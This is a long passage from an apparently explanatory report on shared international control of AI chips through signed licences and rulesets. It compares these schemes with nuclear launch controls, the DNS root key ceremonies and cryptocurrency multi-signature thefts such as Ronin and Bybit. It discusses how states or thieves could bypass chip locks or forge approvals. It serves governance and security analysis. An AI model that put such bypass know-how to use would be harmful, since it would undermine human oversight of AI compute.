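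FlexHEG partly removes that weakness because the ruleset is separate from the licence. State A could protect itself from exclusion by licensing its own data centres indefinitely, but they would still have to obey the agreed rules, which A couldn't change alone.

This protection has gaps. A's chips would still lock down, regardless of any licences A had issued, if the ruleset expired and too few approvers signed an extension. If a data centre in A began doing something dangerous that the rules did not cover, the other states could not stop it by refusing licences. They would have to persuade A to intervene, or agree with A on a new rule and wait for it to take effect.

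### From enforced rules to verification

The proposal became more cautious between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 report presented updates signed by k of n parties as the central mechanism, and suggested that all chips could return to a permanent baseline if the rules became too intrusive. The 2025 overview made enforced rulesets only one option. Petrie and colleagues came to think that chips could not judge compliance entirely on their own, partly because harmful intent is not visible in a computation. They also worried that states would see binding international rules as violating their sovereignty.

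They now think the best way to preserve the spirit of Dalrymple's idea would probably be to use the hardware for verification, without forced updates. Chips would prove how their owners had used them, and states would respond to violations by other means. An owner could also lock its own chips to a rule for a fixed period, in a way that others could check. Two states might each lock some of their chips, then add more as the other did the same.

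Aarne and Petrie also favour verification because a state that broke the protection on its chips could ignore the rules while its rivals still had to follow them. If that state was an approver, it could also veto changes that would free its rivals to respond. Under a verification-only agreement, its rivals could abandon the limits as soon as they detected the violation.

They use a simple model of two rival powers to compare the options. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing it is worth 0, as is a catastrophe. If a race ends in catastrophe with probability d, and the first side to break the agreement wins an otherwise safe race with probability p, then breaking it is unattractive as long as

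W × (1 − d) × p < 1.

With W = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable if p is below about 0.74. If quick detection under verification keeps p at 0.6, breaking the agreement is worth 0.81, so both sides keep it. If secretly bypassing an enforced ruleset raises p to 0.8, that value rises to 1.08, and breaking the agreement becomes the better choice. These values of p are invented, and the result is sensitive to W. If W were 2, the agreement would be stable only with p below about 0.56.

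The model assumes that a state can find a way around the rules. If doing so required slow physical tampering with every chip, a cheating state would gain little before others noticed, and an enforced ruleset could be the more stable choice. It would also avoid a danger of verification-only agreements, in which both sides have many unrestricted chips that they could use for forbidden work as soon as the agreement collapsed.

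After the move to verification, states could no longer slow each other's chips remotely, even in an emergency. This would prevent a rival's signature from being used to shut down a state's data centres, but it would also prevent an international majority from shutting them down.

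## Nuclear launch controls

Sastry and colleagues cited nuclear weapons as a precedent for requiring several signatures before a dangerous training run. The United States requires several people to act before a land-based nuclear missile can launch, but the president alone decides whether to launch it. Applying this precedent to joint control of AI chips therefore requires distinguishing the power to order an action from the power to carry it out.

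### Coded locks inside weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock inside a nuclear weapon that prevents anyone without the code from using it. The lock separates the weapon from the permission to use it, because the troops guarding the weapon don't have the code. It doesn't count the people who enter the code, although Sastry and colleagues described PALs as requiring several authorized people.

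President Kennedy ordered the installation of PALs in June 1962. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004), in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, traces the order to worries about American weapons in Europe. Congress wanted firmer control over weapons on allied territory. In *The secret code is 00000000* (2004), Bellovin adds the risks that Soviet troops would overrun weapons near the West German border or that a desperate junior officer would fire one. The US military disliked the suggestion that it could not be trusted and feared that the locks would fail in a war. The generals accepted the locks because locked weapons could safely be placed nearer the front.

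Bellovin, who has never had access to classified information, infers from published work that the lock does not contain the secret that opens it, so taking one apart would not reveal how to arm the weapon. Petrie's off-switch has the same property because each chip stores only public keys. The newer nuclear locks permanently disable the weapon after too many wrong codes.

Installation was slow. Bellovin reports that some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and that half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

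Permissive action links (PALs) let the United States control nuclear weapons stationed in West Germany. Multi-party schemes are meant to replace the equivalent arrangement for chips, in which a single state holds the only key to processors abroad.

### Two officers and two crews

The two-person rule applies to people who handle nuclear weapons. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic Missile System* (2023) requires at least two authorized people to be present during any operation with a weapon, and they must know enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorized step. The second person serves as a witness and need not hold a key.

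Launching a Minuteman III, the American land-based long-range missile, takes more than a witness. A squadron has 50 missile silos and five underground launch control centres, each with a crew of two officers. Any of the centres can command any of the silos. A launch goes as follows:

1. A coded order arrives, and both officers check that it is authentic.
2. The crew enters an unlock code from the order, which enables the missiles to accept a launch command.
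3. The two officers turn their keys or switches together, which sends one launch vote.
4. A second vote arrives from another centre, and the missiles launch.

The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes an older control room where the two key switches were 12 feet apart, so one person could not turn both. The second vote could also come from an airborne command post.

In Wiese's Air Force article *The myth of the big red button*, an officer says that "One crew can't launch by themselves". This is true of an immediate launch, but the safety rules also provide for a single vote. A timer delays it for at least 30 minutes so that the other centres can notice the command and inhibit it by sending a signal that stops the launch. The timer implies that a single vote takes effect if no other centre inhibits it. The U.S. Air Force's *Safety Rules for the Intercontinental Ballistic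 Missile Weapon Systems* (1996) set the minimum delay at six hours for one version of the missile system.

Crews must start to inhibit a launch as soon as they see an unauthorized command. But Wiese reports that several centres together can override a centre that tries to inhibit a launch, so one crew cannot delay an authorized launch indefinitely.

The missiles therefore have two launch thresholds. Two of five crews can launch at once, and one of five can launch after a delay if the others stay silent. A crew that wants to stop a lone vote has to act, whereas under the simple k-of-n rules described earlier, a signatory blocks a command by doing nothing.

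A chip authority could copy this for emergencies. Three of five states could order an immediate stop, while one state's order would take effect after 30 minutes unless another state objected. Missile crews are on duty around the clock, but the officials who might object to a chip order might not be, so the delay would have to give them enough time to respond. If each of the other four states takes two hours on average to respond, with independent and exponentially distributed times as before, there is a 37% chance that none of them responds within 30 minutes, which would let a wrongful order take effect. A two-hour delay reduces that chance to 1.8%, but makes the lone order slower than collecting three signatures, which takes 1.57 hours on average.

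The Air Force also has rules for when centres drop out. If only one centre can still monitor and inhibit the missiles, the 1996 rules require its crew to remove the launch codes and keep only the inhibit code, except at certain higher levels of alert. To launch from a single centre, the Air Force would put two full crews inside it, and both would have to authenticate the order. So losing independent checks normally removes the power to launch. Designers of a chip authority could likewise decide in advance which powers remain if signatories drop out. For example, they might let the remaining states extend existing licences but not change the list of signatories.

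If the crews are dead or cut off, an aircraft can take over. Crews regularly reset a timer that keeps the missiles from accepting commands from the air. If the timer runs out, the missiles will accept those commands. The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* stresses that this is not an automatic launch, because someone still has to send the order.

### One person decides

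The president, rather than any of these people, decides whether the country should use nuclear weapons. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, the president has sole authority to order a launch, and military leaders and Congress need not agree and cannot overrule the order. The president can ask for advice. General Mark Milley, then the most senior US military officer, told Congress in 2021 that he was in the "chain of communication" for a launch but not in the chain of command.

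The codes on the card that the president carries prove the president's identity to the Pentagon but don't record anyone else's approval. The crews' codes then prove that the order came from the proper authority, and the two-person rule makes it hard for a lone officer to launch without an order. None of these controls lets a second official veto the president's order, even if that official thinks it is a terrible mistake.

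Officers are required to obey only legal orders, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and perhaps a changed order, rather than a refusal. A single crew that refused would also achieve little, since other crews could send the launch votes.

Some members of Congress want to limit the president's power to order a nuclear launch when the country is not already under nuclear attack. One bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would require the Secretary of Defense to inform Congress before acting on a launch order if Congress has not declared war. The difference between informing Congress and getting its consent also matters for the American AI shutdown bills of 2026.

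Bellovin writes that the Soviet Union used three-party control by the military, the KGB (its security service) and a political officer. The three came from institutions with different jobs and some reason to distrust one another, which made them more independent than two officers from one squadron. When the United States offered the Soviet Union PAL technology in 1971, it declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people".

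However, this account is a single line in lecture slides. Bellovin does not specify whether all three had to approve a launch, or only had to be present to guard the weapons and carry out an order. The second arrangement would be a stricter version of the American two-person rule, and one leader would still decide whether to launch. The account also does not show how Russia makes that decision today.

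### Seven minutes to decide

The usual argument for leaving the decision to one person is speed. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who became a researcher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, gives a timeline for a Russian missile attack in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019).

| Minutes after the Russian launch | Event |
|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missile's heat |
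| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that it is an attack |
| 4–9 | The president and any advisers who can be reached join a conference |
| 9–10 | A commander briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–17 | The president considers the options |
| 17–17.5 | The president chooses one and proves his or her identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon sends the launch order |
| 20–22 | Crews verify the order, unlock the missiles and send launch signals |
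| 22–27 | The land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode in the United States |

In Blair's timeline, the president has about seven minutes to decide whether to launch. The Congressional Research Service reports estimates of less than ten minutes for this decision. Once the president decides, it takes about four and a half minutes for the order to reach the crews and the first missiles to leave. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast might arrive sooner, in about 15 minutes. If the warning, briefing and execution still took as long as in Blair's timeline, the president would have about 30 seconds to decide.

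Joint execution is fast because most of the work is done in advance. Military planners have already written the attack options, so the president picks one from a book instead of composing an order. The order is about half the length of a tweet and contains the option, the launch time and the unlock codes. Crews follow a checklist. *Appendix 4.1 Missile Combat Crew Selection Training and Duties* (2016) describes trainees who had 25 to 30 simulator sessions, some of which ended with the launch of a whole squadron's missiles. According to Wiese, serving crews spend three days a month on war orders, three on the weapon system and three on codes.

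Requiring a second decision-maker could make a launch order late, but having a spare official would reduce that risk. Suppose an official takes three minutes on average to join the conference and decide, again with independent and exponentially distributed times. A single official would miss a seven-minute deadline 10% of the time. If the order needed two particular officials, it would be late 18% of the time. If any two of three officials could give it, it would be late only 2.6% of the time, because the third could replace an official who was out of reach. Blair notes that advisers sometimes fail to join the conference in time, both in exercises and in real situations, so spare signatories would matter. The calculation leaves out disagreement between officials and attacks that make everyone unreachable at once.

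A chip authority could prepare in the same way. States might agree on a short list of responses, such as slowing one data centre or refusing all licences above a certain size, and keep officers on duty who could sign any of them. A drill would show whether three signatures can be collected in minutes.

According to Blair, US Strategic Command, which oversees nuclear forces, mistakenly retransmitted a practice launch order as a real one during an exercise. To prevent a similar mistake, test commands for chips should use separate keys that chips in service don't accept.

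Prepared plans can also push a leader towards using them. Blair (2014) quotes General Lee Butler, a former commander of US strategic forces, who believed that planners had built a process that "powerfully biased" the president towards launching before enemy warheads arrived. The United States received several false warnings of attack during the Cold War, and some analysts conclude that it should give up the option of a quick launch. Others reply that a president can always choose to wait, and that presidents and their advisers today would be unlikely to mistake ambiguous data for an all-out attack. Butler's account gives reason to doubt that the freedom to wait is enough, because the process that offers the president this choice also sets the deadline for making it.

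### Did the launch code consist of zeros?

In 2004, Blair alleged that the code for enabling Minuteman missiles had been 00000000 until 1977 because the Air Force worried more about a delayed launch than an unauthorized one. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the Air Force replied that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

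In response, Blair (2015) cited the 1973 version of a technical manual, which required crews to keep the eight code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code. By March 1978, it included a step for inserting an unlock code. Blair also quotes a declassified official history for 1977, which describes a plan to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them and sending it with the launch order instead.

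The manual alone is not conclusive, because "normal conditions" might not have included a launch. Together with the missing checklist step and Blair's own experience as a launch officer, though, it makes his account more likely than the Air Force's denial. Whatever the digits were, the official history supports the more important point that crews already had everything they needed to enable the missiles before the change. Requiring two votes still protected against one rogue crew, but two crews that conspired would not have needed any code they didn't already have.

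Bellovin objects that Blair's original essay confused two kinds of lock. A permissive action link (PAL) is inside the weapon, while the disputed code belonged to a launch control, which regulates the missile. The all-zero code did not surprise him, though, because the Pentagon greatly feared that a fault would prevent it from using its weapons. In *When your security is too secure* (2025), Bellovin adds that the launch locks were meant to restrain launch crews, and that senior officers had access to the codes.

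In 1977, the Air Force took the code out of the room to compensate for a weaker two-person rule. It wanted fewer crews to save money, and it planned to ease their extra work by letting one officer sleep while the other stayed on duty. The current rules still let one officer sleep, but not while the centre's blast door is unsecured. Crews have broken this rule at least twice, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny*. A crew that ignores a rule about staying awake still can't enter a code it doesn't have.

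Chip signatories would face similar pressure, because a late licence could stop a hospital's computers. A state might set its server to sign every request, or sign months of licences in advance. The chips would then receive three valid signatures without anyone deciding whether to grant each licence.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Missile crews all serve in one chain of command. The Air Force selects and trains them to carry out valid orders, and its reliability programme, in Wiese's account, also screens out people who might not turn their keys when ordered. Their agreement is therefore evidence that the order is authentic, not that it is wise. If someone captured the presidency, every crew would receive a valid order, and adding a third or fourth vote would not help. By contrast, states that held chip keys would be useful because each could judge the request for itself and refuse.

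A missile stays in its silo if nobody acts, which is the safe outcome. Inaction can do harm with AI chips, either by leaving a dangerous system running if the chips need a stop command, or by shutting down harmless systems if the chips need licences to run. Nobody can recall a Minuteman after launch, but states can relicense a chip that was stopped by mistake. A low approval threshold is therefore easier to defend for a brief slowdown than for a launch.

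The Air Force controls the silos, the cables and the guards, so its locks only need to hold until the guards respond. An AI chip may sit for years in a building owned by the state the lock is meant to restrain. Permissive action links (PALs) on nuclear weapons abroad are a closer comparison, but American troops normally kept custody of those weapons.

Rival states play no part in any of these American procedures, but allies do in one case. U.S. Air Force rules keep American weapons in U.S. custody until a valid order permits their transfer to another country's forces. For an ally's aircraft to deliver such a weapon, the United States has to release it and the ally has to be willing to fly. Either government can therefore veto the weapon's use by that route, but only by withholding its own part, not by disabling something in the other's territory.

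## The key ceremonies of the internet's naming system

The people who unlock the internet's master signing key come from separate organisations and several countries, unlike missile crews. The Domain Name System turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let a computer check that nobody has forged or altered the answer. The master key, called the root key signing key or root key, is at the top of the chain of keys behind those signatures.

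ICANN, a non-profit corporation, coordinates the naming system. Its affiliate Public Technical Identifiers (PTI) manages the root key and publishes the rules for doing so through IANA, the part of ICANN's work that covers the system's root. The root key signs very little, while a second key, held by the American company Verisign, signs the data at the top of the naming system every day. About four times a year, PTI holds a ceremony at which the root key signs Verisign's public key, so that computers will trust Verisign's key for another three months.

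### The key holders and the two sites

PTI keeps the root key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. The sites hold the same key and equivalent equipment, and ceremonies normally alternate between them. Each site has its own seven volunteers, called crypto officers, and IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of the seven to activate a module. Seven more volunteers hold shares of the key that encrypts the backups, which are for use if all the modules fail.

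| Group | Members | Number needed | What each member holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crypto officers, Culpeper | 7 | 3 | Key to a deposit box at the site |
| Crypto officers, El Segundo | 7 | 3 | Key to a deposit box at the site |
| Recovery key share holders | 7 | 5 | Share of the key that encrypts the backups |

The trusted community representatives may not be affiliated with PTI, ICANN or Verisign, and they must come from separate organisations. The policy has no rule about nationality. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists a recovery holder from Trinidad and Tobago and former officers from Benin and Uruguay, but five of the twelve reserves are from the United States. All the representatives are private volunteers, whereas most chip proposals would give the keys to governments.

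Having two sites makes the key easier to use and harder to block. Any three officers at either site can activate a module, but a boycott would need five at each, or ten in all. If a captor had the same invented 10% chance of controlling each officer as in earlier examples, it would have a 5.1% chance of controlling at least three at one site or the other, and about a three in 100 million chance of controlling enough to block both sites.

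### A ceremony in April 2026

The ceremony described in IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61* took place in Culpeper on 30 April 2026 and covered July to September. A ceremony goes roughly as follows:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign sends PTI a file containing the public keys that it wants signed, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, two safe controllers open the two safes, one for the module and one for the smart cards that activate it.
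3. Three officers each unlock a deposit box inside the second safe and take out a card. According to Stackscale's *Root DNSSEC KSK ceremony*, each box needs both the officer's key and one that the ceremony administrator holds.
4. The cards go into the module one at a time.
5. The participants check the fingerprint of Verisign's file, and the module signs the keys. At least three officers must stay for as long as the module is active.
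6. PTI sends the signatures to Verisign, and the equipment goes back into the safes in sealed, numbered bags.

The module may also ask for a PIN, but the published policy sets it to 11223344 for every card, so the protection comes from possession of the cards.

The organisers allowed four and a half hours for the ceremony. Judging by the log time stamps, the module began signing about an hour and three quarters after the scheduled start and finished three sets of signatures within about ten minutes. PTI was replacing the root key at the time, so it wanted alternative signatures in case it had to withdraw the new key.

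Getting people to the site takes far longer. The policy requires PTI to be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, which would be much too slow for an emergency command to AI chips.

### A faulty safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault that kept them out of one of the safes. In *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40*, PTI's president, Kim Davies (2020), postponed the ceremony and named Culpeper as a possible alternative. Moving there would have required that site's own officers to assemble.

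Repairs began on the morning of Friday 14 February. Davies (2020) reported in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* that by the following afternoon in California, workers had opened the safe and were fitting a new lock. PTI moved the ceremony from 21:00 UTC on 12 February to 00:00 UTC on 16 February, a delay of 75 hours. The delay caused no interruption because the signatures from the previous ceremony covered the period up to the end of March. If chips had depended on that safe for 24-hour licences, they would all have stopped before the repair was finished.

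The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, but the pandemic prevented the officers from travelling. PTI kept the date and moved the ceremony to El Segundo, nearer its staff. Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* reports that four volunteers sent in their deposit-box keys and that staff stood in for them. PTI had also considered drilling the boxes open, according to The Register (2020). Without a ceremony, computers that check signatures would have started rejecting answers in July, as Domain Incite explained.

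Staff also signed nine months' worth of keys instead of the usual three. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* shows that the next ceremony took place 294 days later, on 11 February 2021, and again covered nine months. The one after that was in October 2021. Those three ceremonies covered seven quarters, which would normally have required seven ceremonies.

Spare officers protect well against mishaps that affect officers separately. If each of the seven had an independent 80% chance of being able to attend, at least three could do so 99.5% of the time. The pandemic kept them all at home at the same time, so the system depended instead on keys sent by post and signatures made in advance.

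### Signing months in advance

Each root-key signature is valid for at most 21 days, so a ceremony produces a series of signatures with successive dates, which Verisign uses in turn. For example, IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* lists the task for the 12 November 2026 ceremony as signing for January to March 2027, a period that ends 139 days after the ceremony.

Because signatures are made in advance, a jammed safe or a missed flight does no harm for weeks. But officers cannot take back a signature once the module has produced it. If they discovered in January that Verisign was misusing its key, refusing to attend the next ceremony would have no effect until April.

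States could likewise sign 90 daily licences for AI chips at one meeting, and the effect would depend on who kept them.

| Who keeps the 90 licences | How long chips can run without another meeting | Longest wait for a stop if the states change their minds |
|---|---|---|
| The chips' owners | 90 days | 90 days |
| A custodian that releases one a day | 90 days | 1 day if the custodian cooperates, otherwise 90 |
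| Nobody, because the states sign daily | 1 day | 1 day |

Under PTI's rules, PTI sometimes acts as this kind of custodian. Signatures normally may not expire more than 180 days in the future. If PTI expects a long disruption and makes signatures that expire later than that, it must store them and release each one only when its expiry date is within 180 days. A custodian of chip licences could stop the chips quickly by withholding licences that three states had signed, but it could do this without anyone else's agreement. It could not license a chip that the states had not approved.

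Signing licences in advance would not work with Petrie's embedded off-switch, because each licence must be issued in response to a random number that the chip has just generated. The states could instead grant a three-month allowance in one licence, but they could not then stop the chip for at least three months, just as if the owner held all 90 licences.

### What the volunteers' keys control

The officers' keys open boxes inside PTI's own buildings. The policy requires each site to store everything needed to activate its modules, including the cards. A module needs three cards to work, but it cannot verify that the people inserting them are officers. Anyone who can open the safes and drill three boxes can therefore use the root key.

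IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) tells staff to do that if the officers can't attend, their physical keys are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. Staff must notify the officers and film the event, but do not need the officers' consent. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary root key in a different module elsewhere.

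The procedure is for emergencies, but drilling would also work if the officers refused to come. The boycott by ten officers described earlier would therefore stop ordinary ceremonies without taking the key away from PTI. The volunteers cannot use the key without PTI, and even the recovery holders, who keep their own shares, would need the encrypted backups in PTI's safes.

PTI also controls the rules, under ICANN's direction. On 7 April 2020, sixteen days before the pandemic ceremony, it amended them to allow extra advance signatures. The current version requires Verisign's agreement and approval by both organisations' executives, but doesn't give the officers a vote. The amendment was a sensible response to the pandemic, but it shows that the quorum controls only one step in the process.

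The United States could also reach the key without the volunteers, because both sites are on its territory. In 2010, ICANN provided the signing service on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, according to the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative's *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). PTI now works under a contract from ICANN, but American police could still enter the buildings, and a court could give orders to the staff. There is no publicly known attempt to seize the key. According to APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), the modules can destroy the key if someone tampers with them. That would not stop someone who activated a module normally with three cards.

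If a chip authority copied this arrangement, the host state would have nearly as much power as if it held the only key, even if all the officers were foreign. A three-of-five rule restrains the host only if the other states keep their keys at home and sign there. Signing would also be faster because their officers would not have to travel.

Witnesses make misuse harder to hide. PTI publishes a draft script before each ceremony and broadcasts the event live. For the April 2026 ceremony, it also released the module's logs, the signing computer's software and footage from three cameras. IANA (2026) reports that outside auditors have found no exceptions in sixteen consecutive audits of the root key. Between ceremonies, a broken seal would show that someone had opened a bag, though perhaps only when staff next looked. Cameras and seals can expose an insider or embarrass a government, but they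 can't undo a signature. They would also be less useful if automatic servers issued the chips' licences, because auditors would have to examine software and billions of log entries instead of watching a few people in a room.

### Replacing the root key in devices already in use

Resolvers are computers that look up names for users. Those that check signatures store the root public key, much as an AI chip would store a regulator's. Between 2024 and 2026, PTI replaced the root key in resolvers that it did not own around the world.

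Most resolvers can learn a new key automatically. PTI publishes it alongside the old one, in a list that the old key has signed, and a resolver that keeps seeing it there for 30 days begins to trust it. The wait also gives people time to notice a key that a thief has tried to introduce. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives the timetable:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 April 2024 | PTI generates the new key |
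| 11 January 2025 | The new key appears in the naming system |
| 10 February 2025 | The first resolvers finish the 30-day wait |
| 11 October 2026 | The new key starts signing |
| 11 January 2027 | PTI is due to revoke the old key |
| 22 March 2027 | PTI is due to remove the old key |

The new key was almost two and a half years old when it began signing. PTI had generated an earlier replacement in 2023 but abandoned it after switching to new security modules. The old key had been signing for eight years, since October 2018. APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) mentions a nominal period of five years. PTI now plans to change the key every three years, partly so that software and procedures are exercised regularly.

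By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their status had adopted the new key, according to ICANN. JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) reports that four days after the change, ICANN announced that the change had gone as planned and that ICANN was assessing reports of some affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* reports that one administrator's older mail servers could no longer look up signed names, which delayed email. A router owner reported that the device's firmware contained only the old key.

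Someone running a resolver can fix a missed key change by installing the new key by hand. This wouldn't work for AI chips, because an owner who could install any key could install their own and license the chip forever. If 1% of a million chips missed a key change, 10,000 would stop, and each would need an update that it could verify without the new key. Chips in storage during the change would be especially likely to miss it.

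Petrie's embedded design can't accept new keys, since its public keys are part of the circuit. But manufacturers could include a standby key from the start. The root key's replacement spent 21 months on standby, and IANA notes that a long standby period allows an earlier switch if necessary. For chips, a separate group of officials could keep the standby private key in different modules, so that one theft or fault would be less likely to affect both keys. The chips would also need a secure way to stop accepting the old key.

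The automatic method depends on honest people holding the old key, because a thief could use it to introduce another key. If PTI had to create a temporary root key in an emergency, it would publish the public half and ask the people who run resolvers to install it. They could decline if they suspected that someone had taken control of ICANN, a choice that the owners of locked chips would not have.

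## Shared keys and emergency councils in cryptocurrency systems

Cryptocurrency systems provide the largest public record of k-of-n control under attack and time pressure. Anyone who controls enough keys can take the money immediately, without entering a building like PTI's, and the victim can rarely reverse the transfer. Transactions are recorded on a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Explanations of how thieves got in are less certain because they come mostly from the victims and security companies.

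### Five keys within one company's reach

Ronin is the blockchain behind the video game Axie Infinity. Its bridge, which moves money between Ronin and other blockchains, paid out when five of nine computers called validators had signed. According to Trend Micro's *Hacker Steals Over $600M in Crypto From Axie Infinity's Ronin Network* (2022), the game's developer, Sky Mavis, ran four of the nine, and a separate organisation, Axie DAO, ran a fifth.

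Sky Mavis did not have enough keys of its own to authorize a withdrawal. In November 2021, Axie DAO let the company sign on the DAO's behalf to cope with a surge in transactions. The security company Halborn explains that the arrangement ended a month later, but nobody withdrew the permission. Sky Mavis could therefore still produce five of the nine signatures, and in March 2022 an attacker who had broken into the company used all five to withdraw about $625 million.

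If nine independent parties had held the keys, each with the invented 10% chance of capture used earlier, a thief would have had a 0.09% chance of capturing at least five. At Ronin, capturing one party was enough, so the chance was 10% under the same assumption. Withdrawing the old permission would have lowered it only to 4.1%, even if five different organisations held the other keys, because a thief who had captured Sky Mavis would have needed only one more key.

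States that share control of AI chips might make similar arrangements. If one state's signing service failed, an ally could offer to sign for it until the service was repaired. This permission should have an expiry date that the key-storage device enforces, so nobody has to remember to cancel it.

Sky Mavis noticed the theft six days after it happened. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*. Forged chip licences would be even easier to miss, because no money would disappear from anyone's account. To find them, the states would have to compare the licences chips had used with their own signing records.

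Sky Mavis later promised to expand from nine validators to 21, according to Blockworks' *Following Hack, Sky Mavis Reopening Ronin Bridge With Enhanced Security*. The extra keys help only if different organisations hold them, because under a majority rule a company that ran 11 of the 21 validators could still sign alone.

### Valid signatures on a false transaction

In February 2025 thieves took about $1.5 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange, without stealing its keys. The money was in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline, and several employees had to approve each transfer. The employees used another company's platform, Safe{Wallet}, to prepare and display the transactions.

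Investigators working for Bybit soon found that the attackers seemed to have compromised one developer's computer at the platform's supplier, according to The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* (2025). On the day of the theft, Trail of Bits' *The $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) had suggested that they had broken into several signers' devices. Through the developer's computer, the attackers changed what Bybit's employees saw. The signers saw a routine transfer on the screen, but the request they approved gave the attackers control of the wallet, as NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* describes. The request carried three valid signatures, according to CertiK's *Bybit Incident Technical Analysis*. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

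The signers had another chance to notice. Each approval went through a hardware device that received the real transaction, but they did not check the full details on it, according to Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft*. This mistake is common and partly the fault of the tools. *What I Sign Is Not What I See* (2026) points out that engineers designed wallet signatures for computers to verify, so people often see only fragments of what they are authorizing. Approving a transaction without understanding it is called blind signing.

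*Intent-Bound Authorization for Cryptocurrency Withdrawals Under Backend Compromise* (2026) proposes that independent signers each decode the exact data they are about to sign and work out its effects, instead of trusting a display. It compares this to European payment rules, which require an approval code to be valid only for a specific amount and payee.

An ordinary chip licence would be easy to check this way because it contains little more than the chip's identity, a serial number and an allowance. A FlexHEG update is much harder to check because the states sign the fingerprint of a large piece of firmware. The new firmware can also change the rules for approving later updates, much as the false transaction replaced the program that controlled Bybit's wallet. Each state would need its own engineers to inspect the source code, build the firmware from it and confirm that the fingerprints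 match. This might take weeks, which is acceptable for a routine update but not for an urgent repair.

A signer who spots a false command also has to warn the others. Suppose an attacker sends a false command to five states in turn, needs three signatures, and has a 50% chance of fooling each state. If a state that notices the deception only refuses to sign, the attacker can move on to the next state, and the attack as a whole succeeds half the time. If the first state to notice warns the rest, the attacker has to fool the first three in a row, and the chance of success falls to 12.5%.

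These defences assume that someone looks at each command, but computers would sign most chip licences. A theft from Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange, shows the danger of automated signing. On 29 October 2026 attackers took about $6.3 billion from its online wallets, most of it within about 20 minutes, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Inside the Binance hack*. Binance's software checks each withdrawal against the exchange's policies and then signs it. Valid signatures appeared on many blockchains in quick succession, so TRM Labs, which analyses blockchain transactions, concluded that this software had signed for the attackers.

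Binance has found no evidence that its keys leaked, but it had not published a full explanation when Computer Crime Research Center's *Binance Hit by Record $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) appeared, so TRM's account is plausible but unconfirmed. If TRM's account is right, the choice of signature method did not protect the wallets, which used several different methods. For chips, each state's server would need its own list of permitted data centres and its own limits on how much to license, stored where the people sending requests could not change them.

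### The council that can change Arbitrum

Some cryptocurrency systems give a small group the power to act in an emergency. One of the best documented is the Security Council of Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions for the Ethereum blockchain. People who own Arbitrum's ARB token vote on changes as the ArbitrumDAO, and they elect the council's 12 members. Under *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*, any nine members can change the network's software immediately, but only in a "true security emergency", and they must publish a report afterwards.

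Any four members can block an action by refusing to sign, so the constitution recommends electing no more than three people from any one organisation or group of organisations. It sets no geographic quota, but *Security Council Members*, a statement of duties on Arbitrum's forum, says members should come from different regions and time zones and take part in drills.

Token holders replace six council members a year, so a full term is about two years. The Arbitrum Foundation, which supports the network, can reject candidates who fail its legal checks. Nine members can expel the others and choose temporary replacements, much as three of five FlexHEG approvers could remove the other two. Unlike those approvers, the council is subject to a larger body that can reduce its powers or abolish it.

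Emergency and routine council actions need the same nine signatures and differ in how long they must wait.

| Way to change the software | Who approves | Minimum delay |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency action | 9 of 12 council members | None |
| Routine council action | 9 of 12 council members | About 18 days |
| Proposal by token holders | Majority vote with a minimum turnout | About 42 days |

Routine actions used to need only seven signatures, according to the auditor ChainSecurity. The delay gives users time to withdraw their money if they object. Owners of AI chips could not withdraw their chips from the system, but a delay would let them finish important work or challenge the decision in court.

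Delays can also weaken security. A council member who wants to replace a signing key has to wait the full 18 days, according to Goverland, and the old key keeps working until then.

With the same 10% chance of capturing each member, a captor would have about a one in six million chance of controlling nine of the 12, but a 2.6% chance of controlling the four needed to block an emergency action. The high threshold makes sense because nine members can change almost anything, but it also requires most members to be reachable. If each were reachable 80% of the time, independently of the others, at least nine would be available in only 79% of emergencies.

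### How long emergency actions have taken

The Foundation's reports and press accounts allow a rough comparison of four emergency actions.

| Emergency action | When the clock starts | Time until execution |
|---|---|---|
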